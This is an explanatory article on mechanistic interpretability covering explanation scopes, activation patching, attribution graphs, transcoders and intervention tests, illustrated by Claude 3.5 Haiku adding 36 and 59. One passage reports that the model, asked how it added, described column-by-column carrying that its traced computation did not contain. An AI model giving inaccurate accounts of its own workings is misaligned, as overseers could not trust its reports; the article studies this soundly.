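# Explaining one output, a class of inputs, or many models in mechanistic interpretability

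## Three scopes of explanation and the concepts they need

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. A network turns inputs into outputs using its weights, often billions of numbers, which a training procedure sets automatically. Developers design that procedure, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Most of the research is now on language models, which read a text and predict how it continues.

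Suppose such a model reads "36+59=" and continues with "95". One can ask why this model gave 95 in this case, how the model adds two-digit numbers, or whether language models in general add this way. The answers differ widely in scope, so it helps to state them with their quantifiers, the words such as "one" and "every" that specify what a claim covers.

- A single-output explanation covers one model M and one input x: in M, on x, these parts produced the output by these steps.
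- A class-level explanation covers one model M and a stated set of inputs D: for every x in D, M reaches its output by these steps. For two-digit addition, D might be the 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99.
- A universal explanation covers a population P of separately trained models as well as D: for every model in P and every x in D, the model reaches its output by these steps.

In practice researchers seldom mean "every". They mean most inputs, or an average over inputs, and a careful author states which.

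Surveys of the field usually make only one distinction of scope. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts local explainability, which accounts for a particular prediction, with mechanistic interpretability, which accounts for a model's inner workings. That division ties scope to method, but a researcher can look inside a model and still explain only a single output. Sharkey and colleagues trace the division to two research questions, "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Both questions concern a single model. The field's term for what extends across models is universality, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines as the extent to which similar internal structures form "across different LMs and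 tasks".

### Inputs and models as separate dimensions

A phrase like "across different LMs and tasks" bundles two kinds of generality. A claim can widen over inputs, over models, or over both:

| | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Why did M answer 95 to "36+59="? | Do five models reach 95 on "36+59=" by the same steps? |
| A set of inputs D | How does M add two-digit numbers? | Do models in general add two-digit numbers this way? |

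The top right cell, which covers one input across many models, is easy to overlook. If five models follow the same steps on a single prompt (the text a model receives), such as one addition problem, we learn what the models have in common on that prompt but almost nothing about how they handle addition in general.

Both dimensions need boundaries, and neither has obvious ones. For D, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons, the network's smallest units, that mattered most when a model did arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The top-ranked neurons were largely the same in all three formats, while lower-ranked ones were increasingly specific to one format. A description of "how the model adds" will therefore depend on whether D contains word problems.

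*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. A population of models could be as narrow as training runs that differ only in their starting parameters, or as wide as all language models. Trott finds no clear principles for what would make a sample of the wide population representative, so most claims about "language models" rest on whichever models the researchers happened to study.

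### What each claim predicts, and why one does not imply the next

An explanation of a single output predicts what will happen if someone alters the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They describe one pathway that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from the numbers' last digits, 6 and 9. If this is right, making the model treat those digits as 9 and 9 should change the sum's last digit from 5 to 8 and leave its rough size alone. They made that swap on a different prompt, a citation in which the same mechanism helped produce the year 1995, and the model wrote 1998.

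A class-level explanation has to predict behaviour on held-out inputs, meaning members of D that were not used to find the explanation. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) attempts this by using arithmetic machinery located beforehand on reference problems to predict, problem by problem, whether the model's success carries over to other number formats. A universal explanation predicts that members of P that nobody has examined yet will use the same steps.

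An explanation that is correct at one scope can fail at a wider one. Suppose "36+59=95" appeared many times in a model's training text, and the model stores the whole sum in one part. When a researcher removes that part, the model no longer answers 95, and the explanation "the model recalled the sum" passes every test on this prompt. On 47+38, which never appeared in the training text, that part is inactive and the model combines a rough size with a last digit. The explanation of the single output is true, but it doesn't show how the model adds in general. Even if "rough size plus last digit" fits the other 8,099 sums in D, a second model that gets all the same sums right may add column by column and carry the one.

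Both kinds of gap occur in real models. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a small Llama model with extra training on arithmetic lost accuracy when numbers had more digits than those it had trained on, even where its internal representation of the numbers had improved. An explanation that perfectly fits how it adds short numbers would therefore be misleading if extended to long ones. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows the gap between models. It trained networks on addition from scratch and found that when each number enters the network as a single unit of text, several strategies work, and the resulting representations depend on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

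Inferring from a wider scope to a narrower one can also fail. A claim that holds for every input in D holds for 36+59, but an average over D may not. If removing a part lowers the right answer's score by 3 on half of the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the average drop is 1.5, but no single prompt has a drop of that size.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which rises from correlations through the effects of interventions to counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in a particular case). An average effect over prompts belongs to the middle level. A claim about what would have changed the answer to one particular prompt is counterfactual, so the claim with the narrowest scope can require the strongest evidence. Joshi and colleagues regard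 counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in current practice. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, since anyone with access to the weights can rerun the same prompt with one edit and observe the result. However, the rerun doesn't establish whether some other edit would have had the same effect, or whether the result holds for other prompts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. One common pattern was generalising a finding from a single set of inputs beyond that set.

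### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers, and explanations at every scope refer to the same handful of parts.

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model does this in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Models also split numbers differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran its addition experiments only on a Llama model because that model's tokenizer gives most two- and three-digit numbers a single token each, while those of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B do not. One model may therefore produce a sum in a single prediction where another needs several, and a comparison of how the two "add" must first account for this.

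The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position, a running sum that every later part reads from and adds to. The parts come in layers, and a layer holds two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head at one position can read from the streams at that position and earlier ones, never from later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works within one position and transforms what it finds there. For each position, then:

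stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of its MLP block

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities. One pass through the network yields one new token. To write more, the model adds that token to the text and runs again.

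Reading the neurons of an MLP block one by one mostly fails to explain the block, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. According to a common hypothesis, called superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that attention heads and whole MLP blocks also play many unrelated roles across different texts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the model's activity that stand for something a person can describe, such as "this sum ends in 5". Features have no satisfying formal definition, and Lindsey and colleagues call the notion fuzzy.

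A circuit is a small part of a model's graph that its discoverers say produces some behaviour. The graph's nodes are components or features, and its edges are the influences between them. Some researchers build circuits from attention heads and others from features, so two papers on "the addition circuit" may describe different kinds of object. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also objects to the singular, because what researchers call "the circuit" is usually several interacting mechanisms.

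### Ablation, activation patching and the logit difference

To find out whether a part of a model matters, researchers change it and see how the model's output changes. The most basic change is ablation, which removes the part's contribution. Setting the part's output to zero is simple but crude, since later parts may rely on its usual value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results from zeroing and instead replaces each part's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Averaging removes information that varies across the set, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

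Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. The standard illustration comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. Take this sentence and a counterfactual twin that differs in one word:

- Original: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".
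- Twin: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which it should complete with "John".

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1.

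A patch then takes three runs. The researcher runs the twin and saves the output of one attention head at the last token, runs the original untouched for comparison, and finally runs the original again with the saved output in place of the head's own. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 | 11.5 | +3.5 |
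| Twin | 11.5 | 15.0 | −3.5 |
| Original with one head patched from the twin | 14.0 | 12.5 | +1.5 |

The patch lowers the logit difference by 2.0, out of the 7.0 that separate the two sentences, so this one head accounts for about 29% of the gap. Anything that raises both names' logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, which is largely why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most. They also advise checking the separate logits, because the difference can shrink when one name's logit falls or when the other's rises.

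What a patch can reveal depends on the choice of twin. These two sentences have the same names, word order and grammar, and differ only in who gives the apple. A head that only signals that a name comes next behaves the same in both, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Patching with a twin that has Alice in place of Mary would identify the parts that carry the names themselves.

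The direction of patching also matters. Patching from the twin into the original tests whether the model needs a part to keep its answer, while patching from the original into the twin tests whether that part is enough to restore the answer. If two heads can each supply "Mary" alone, patching either one from the twin changes nothing, and only the test in the other direction reveals them. Real models contain such backups, some of which become active only after other parts are damaged. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that contributes 2.0 would appear to contribute 0.6. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an effect of this sort establishes that a part is causally relevant but not what its role is, because several accounts of what the head does may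 fit the same drop.

Even on one prompt, a component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching one place at a time generally cannot establish whether a head that contributes 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head changed. When they directly tested a linked pair of heads from the published IOI circuit, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The measured effect did carry over for this pair, though they treat the result as exploratory.

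The same experiment serves a different purpose at each of the three scopes. One pair of sentences supports a claim about one output. Many pairs give an average over D, and Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that such results do not cover prompts outside the set. To extend the claim to another model, the researcher must first decide what would count as the same head, which testing more prompts cannot settle. Trott points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the ninth head of a given layer in one model has no particular counterpart in the next.

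Researchers also have to choose which part of the model to patch. If each word and the comma count as one token, the IOI sentence has 14 tokens, which gives 2,016 combinations of head and position in GPT-2 small. Testing each combination separately still doesn't show how they work together. Much recent work on single outputs therefore uses attribution graphs, which show which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced its answer to one prompt.

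## Tracing how a model produced one output

Most nodes in an attribution graph are features that were active on the prompt, and each edge has a number that measures how strongly one node influenced a later one. Ameisen and colleagues described the method in March 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues used it in their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

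The main obstacle is that a transformer isn't linear. If a neuron crosses its threshold only when two inputs are combined, there is no single right way to divide the credit between them. The method therefore rebuilds the model separately for each prompt, in a form where influences add up.

### A substitute model that fits one prompt

The rebuilding starts with the MLP blocks. A transcoder is a network trained to produce the same output as an MLP block from the same input, using many features of which only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has sparse features, but it reconstructs the model's activity at a single point instead of computing a block's output from its input. With a transcoder, a researcher can trace how one feature affects another without going through the block's neurons.

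Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(L) is the residual stream at layer L, the feature activations a(L) and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ(L) are:

a(L) = JumpReLU( W_enc(L) · x(L) )

ŷ(L) = sum over layers K ≤ L of W_dec(K→L) · a(K)

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc belongs to one feature, and its product with the stream is that feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU keeps this value if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the vector that one active feature adds to a block's output. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active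 on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Using a cross-layer transcoder shortens the paths in the graphs. For one prompt given to the 18-layer research model that the team used for development, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But the shorter paths can leave out real steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another through successive layers, while the cross-layer graph did not show this.

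The replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLP blocks' outputs. It can run by itself, but not very accurately, because errors build up from layer to layer. After the team removed the easiest test prompts, the best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of those that remained.

That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers next tailor the replacement to the prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record, at each layer and token position, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output, which they add back as a constant error term. They also record how strongly each attention head attended to each position, and the number by which each normalization step divided the stream (transformers rescale the stream before passing it to a component). They freeze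 both at the recorded values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on this prompt.

The exact match is not evidence that the features are right. Even a useless transcoder would match, because its error terms would correct everything it got wrong.

### Why the edges add up

In the local replacement model, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source s to a target t is

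A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the target's pre-activation rises per unit of that activation. w(s→t) is the sum of the contributions along every path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder, whether directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads.

A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges because the residual stream is itself a sum, which starts from the token's embedding (its initial vector). In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error term. A head with a frozen pattern passes on fixed proportions of earlier streams, which are sums of the same kinds of things. The target's encoder therefore multiplies a long sum, and it makes no difference whether one adds first and multiplies afterwards or the other way round:

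h(t) = sum over all sources s of a(s) × w(s→t)

Embeddings and error terms enter this sum with an activation of 1. With invented numbers, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" might have these incoming edges:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | 4.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Feature for "this is an arithmetic problem" | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Error term | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
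| **Pre-activation** | | | **+1.9** |

If the threshold is 1.0, the feature is active at 1.9. Removing the top source would lower the pre-activation to −0.1 and turn the feature off. Its activation would drop by 1.9, not by the edge's full 2.0, because an activation cannot go below zero. So even here, an edge describes exactly what happened, but it predicts the effect of a change only if the change doesn't move the target across its threshold.

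Each new prompt requires a new decomposition. With 47+38, different features are active, the heads attend differently, the normalization steps divide by different numbers, and the error terms change, so the weights change along with the activations. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at a chosen point and diverges from it further away. For example, the line 6x − 9 matches x² at x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 3.1, the line gives 9.6 and x² gives 9.61, but at x = 10, the line gives 51 and x² gives 100.

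### From millions of edges to a readable diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges: a step of 0.5 followed by one of 0.4 gives 0.2. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the strength of all paths between every pair of nodes is

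A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers rank nodes by their total influence on the output and keep those that together account for about 80% of it. They then prune the edges in a similar way, with a cutoff of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers describe both thresholds as arbitrary. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a node that raises the answer's score by one route and lowers it equally by another can rank as highly influential, although its net effect is zero.

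Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so the last step is to label features and group them by hand into "supernodes". In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. A published diagram therefore reflects a good deal of human judgement. It also omits nodes that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect that a prompt is about arithmetic.

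### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The full prompt is "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, features on the two numbers pick out their last digits and their approximate sizes. Attention heads carry this information to the "=" sign, where Lindsey and colleagues trace two main paths:

| Stage | Last digit | Rough magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the numbers | ends in 6; ends in 9 | near 30; near 59 |
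| One number to be added | something ending in 9 | something near 57 |
| Lookup feature | ends in 6 + ends in 9 | near 36 + near 60 |
| Property of the sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

Neither path determines the answer alone. One indicates that the sum ends in 5, and the other that it is near 92. Only 95 fits both, since the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105, so the rough path can be a few units off without causing a mistake. Another path, of intermediate precision, also contributes. Late in the network, the paths converge on features for sums ending in 95 and on the output itself.

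The lookup features act like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs some such step. Suppose a feature at the "=" sign reads the two numbers directly. Its pre-activation is then one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. This gives, for last digits:

h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)

A feature for "the sum ends in 5" has to be active on both 6+9 and 7+8. Because each digit contributes separately to the pre-activation, the pre-activations for these two pairs add up to the same total as those for 6+8 and 7+9. If both of the first two exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so the feature would also respond to 6+8 or 7+9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. No single feature can therefore detect "ends in 5" in one step. A lookup feature avoids the problem by responding to one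 combination, such as 6 and 9, and a later feature can collect all the combinations that end in 5.

Even an explanation of one output depends on other inputs, because those inputs are needed to work out what each feature responds to. The researchers labeled the features in the table by plotting each one's activity on 10,000 sums. Earlier, when they used only examples of ordinary text, they made numerous errors, such as mistaking the "6 + 9" lookup feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

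Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, but no column-by-column procedure. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from human explanations and learned to do it separately.

### What the graph leaves out

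A graph shows only active features, so it misses cases where the model gave an answer because other features were inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when it responds as an assistant, and features for familiar names suppress them. If someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare the prompt with a second one about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

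Error nodes cause a different kind of gap. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one can't go further back. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders tend to reconstruct the model worst on unusual prompts like this one, which are often the prompts that most need explaining.

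The most serious omission comes from freezing attention. An attention head determines which positions to read from as well as moving information, but a graph with frozen patterns shows only what the heads moved and takes the positions as given. For example, one prompt mentions enjoyable visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence, just after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but this explains almost nothing because it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than some other word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it read from option B, but not how it determined that B was right.

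Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and because they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, the estimate isn't a success rate for prompts in general. The published cases all come from that quarter, and even their explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model did. When a graph does give insight, a practised reader can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours.

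### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half of attention. A head decides where to read by giving each earlier position a score, which depends on the residual stream at the current position (the query) and at the earlier one (the key):

score = x(query)ᵀ · W_QK · x(key)

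W_QK is a fixed matrix for each head. If each stream is a sum of features, one can multiply out the product, and every pair of features gets its own term. For a query feature i and a key feature j, with activations a(i) and a(j) and vectors v(i) and v(j), the term is

a(i) × a(j) × ( v(i)ᵀ · W_QK · v(j) )

The attention score is the sum of the contributions from pairs of features and the terms for biases and errors. Sorting the contributions by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend where it did.

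The explanation for "Aunt Sally" has two stages. When the model processes the first "Sally", some attention heads match a "first name" feature at that position with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt", and carry over the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they copy "Sally" forward. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in these heads' input, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

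An explanation of how Haiku produces 95 after "36+59=" may explain little about how it checks a sum that someone else has done. Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23, but Kamath and colleagues used the method and found no clear sign that it computes 23 and compares. At the "23", features for numbers that lie 5 apart interact with the "5" in the question through attention heads that respond to a match, while other heads respond to a mismatch. The same heads help the model judge whether a banana is yellow.

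To connect the scores to the graph, the researchers need to know how much of each edge went through each head, but the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. For this extension, they therefore replaced transcoders with an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one layer. As a result, edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the graph may be even more specific to its prompt. A position's score alone also doesn't determine how much attention it gets, because positions compete. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other word had a low score. The method supplies the scores for the other positions, but researchers still have to search them by hand for what mattered. The graph also still contains error nodes. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the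 Second World War, the team found that features for "correct answer" guide the heads to the right option, but error nodes obscured much of how those features became active.

### Tracing with the model's own neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for an open model with 9 billion parameters takes roughly 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the result is an imperfect copy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the copy may be unnecessary, because graphs built from the model's original neurons can be just as small.

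Their argument depends on what one counts as a neuron. An MLP block computes a list of neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had counted the coordinates of that vector as neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller on a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has".

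The rest of the improvement came from a better way of assigning credit, called RelP. The model runs forwards as usual, but when the researchers calculate backwards how much each neuron affected the output, they treat the nonlinear parts, including attention patterns and normalization denominators, as constants. They also halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities. If a block computes 3 × 4 = 12, the ordinary calculation credits each factor with the full 12, or 24 in total, and halving restores the correct sum. A neuron's score is its activation times the resulting gradient, and an edge's weight is the source neuron's activation times its direct effect on the target, the same formula used for transcoder features. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost completely. That figure is an average over sets of sentences,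 so it describes a task more than any single output.

Arora and colleagues repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' best-known cases, in which Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Haiku's graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on a similar question and found 257. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched Haiku's, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". They call the match striking, given that both the model and the units are different. However, they chose the 23 by hand, after the categories to look for had been published. Their intervention results are better evidence, since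 changing the groups' activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six.

Small graphs aren't necessarily easy to read. One of the "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to words ending in "un", and a "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston. In the same model's addition circuit, one neuron's contribution separates sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, yet its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features clearly more interpretable than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team reported results only for neurons whose weak activations it had discarded, and none for its tracing method using all the neurons instead of the transcoder. The objection is fair about graph size, but it doesn't show that the neurons have meanings as clear as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Tracing neurons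 removes the error nodes that come from imperfect reconstruction, but it still freezes attention, so "Aunt Sally" would be no easier to explain.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling of neurons, so that making neuron graphs readable takes less manual work. The system records which input tokens drive each neuron and which possible outputs the neuron raises or lowers, then groups neurons that are alike in both respects. One language model writes descriptions of each group, and another tests them by predicting the group's behaviour from the description alone. On eight groups from the state-capitals task, the predicted effects on the output had a mean correlation with the true values of 0.81 using generated descriptions and 0.65 using human ones. The two kinds of description did about equally well at predicting the influence of the input tokens. A person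 still has to choose the number of groups. The system also averages the similarity of two neurons over every prompt in the dataset where both appear, so a label describes what a group does across that dataset, which may differ from what it does in one particular answer.

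## Testing an explanation of one output

Because an attribution graph always matches the model's answer, a test must check whether the parts the graph names matter to that answer and act on one another as the graph shows. For example, if "ends in 6" helps to activate a lookup feature, which helps to activate "the sum ends in 5", then suppressing "ends in 6" should weaken the other two. The test must use the original model, because a substitute model can give the same outputs by different steps.

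### Interventions on 36+59

To test their graph for "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set every feature in a group to the negative of its original activation and recorded the effect on the other groups and on the answer.

Suppressing "ends in 6" also suppressed the rest of the last-digit path, including the "6 + 9" lookup features and "the sum ends in 5". The features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" instead led the model to answer 91. Both results support the division into two paths, since the last digit changed each time and the answer stayed in the nineties. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the 98, but adding the remaining 6 to itself would give 92, not 91. Suppressing the rough-size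 features weakened the later features on that path and left the last-digit path alone.

A specific wrong answer such as 98 is better evidence than the loss of 95, because almost any damage can make a model lose an answer. Birardi and Paulo (2025) show this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, using Google's open model Gemma-2-2B and prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They suppressed the features labelled with one entity, boosted those labelled with another, and checked whether the answer switched. They then compared the results with those from the same number of random features in the same layers. In three of their four subject areas, the random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did (88% against 64% for questions about books). But the random features rarely produced the intended new answer.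 With fixed settings, they did so for 5% of pairs of US states, compared with 31% for the labelled features.

Some of what an intervention appears to confirm is guaranteed by the setup of the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns, which makes each direct edge a fixed multiplication. If a graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the answer, then suppressing A is almost certain to lower B. Only the effects on C and on the answer test the graph. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero before the output changed. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on "DAG", and a clear effect required five times that strength. These experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its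 size.

Birardi and Paulo let attention respond to the intervention, which makes their test more demanding. When they also chose the best of seven combinations of feature groups for each pair and tuned the strength, the success rate for states rose from 31% to 73%. It was 78% for books, 42% for companies' founders and 19% for painters. Much of the improvement comes from picking the best combination after seeing the results. With Dallas as the target, boosting the 100 most influential features as one block worked for 6 of the other 49 states (12%). In an earlier run, where the software could split the same features by label and keep whichever subset worked best, the rate was 69%. Some of the combinations also boost features for the answer itself. If amplifying features for "Austin" makes the model say "Austin", that doesn't show that the model normally reaches the answer by way of Texas.

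### Measurements on whole graphs

Case studies cover only the mechanisms that someone chose to test, but two scores describe a whole graph by comparing its features with its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens.

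Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps, and at each step 90% of the input comes from the previous node and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, because an error anywhere along the chain breaks the trace. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
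|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The per-layer version has longer paths, which probably explains why it loses so much more on replacement. Simplifying a graph for human readers lowers both scores. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma, a published handmade diagram keeps 21 features and scores 0.70 and 0.30. Birardi and Paulo's automatic grouping keeps 458 features and scores 0.83 and 0.53.

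Both scores come from the graph alone, so even perfect scores would not show that the original model works as the graph describes. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. That is high enough for the graph to be a useful guide to which experiments to run. But the researchers compared absolute values, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the graph correctly predicts if one feature raises or lowers another.

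A further test compared the local replacement model with the original after the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The discrepancies grew with each layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. The team suspects that the frozen normalization steps cause this, since in the original model these steps would rescale a disturbed stream. A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later is therefore much safer than a claim about a chain through the whole network. The successful case studies are compatible with this finding because they mostly changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the result, whereas a graph implies a specific number for every pair of features.

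### Why this answer and not another

An explanation of why the model answers "95" depends on which other answer it is compared with. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe in *circuit-tracer* (2025) can make attribution graphs for the difference between two logits as well as for a single logit. If the account of 36+59 is right, a graph for "95 and not 85" should show mainly the rough-size path, because features for "ends in 5" raise both logits about equally and cancel out. A graph for "95 and not 94" should show mainly the last-digit path. Both graphs would be correct, but either one alone would give an incomplete picture of how the model adds.

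In patching experiments, the comparison prompt sets the contrast, as with the IOI twins, and according to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, it largely defines the task under study. For example, if the comparison prompt for a multiple-choice question relabels the options from A, B, C, D to 1, 2, 3, 4, patching finds the parts of the model that match an option to its label. If it keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", patching finds the parts that relate the question to the options. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps the correct option's symbol and its content in separate experiments to distinguish the two. Someone who wants to know why a medical model chose option B probably cares about the content, so a circuit for matching labels, even if correctly identified, would not answer their question.

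### Query circuits

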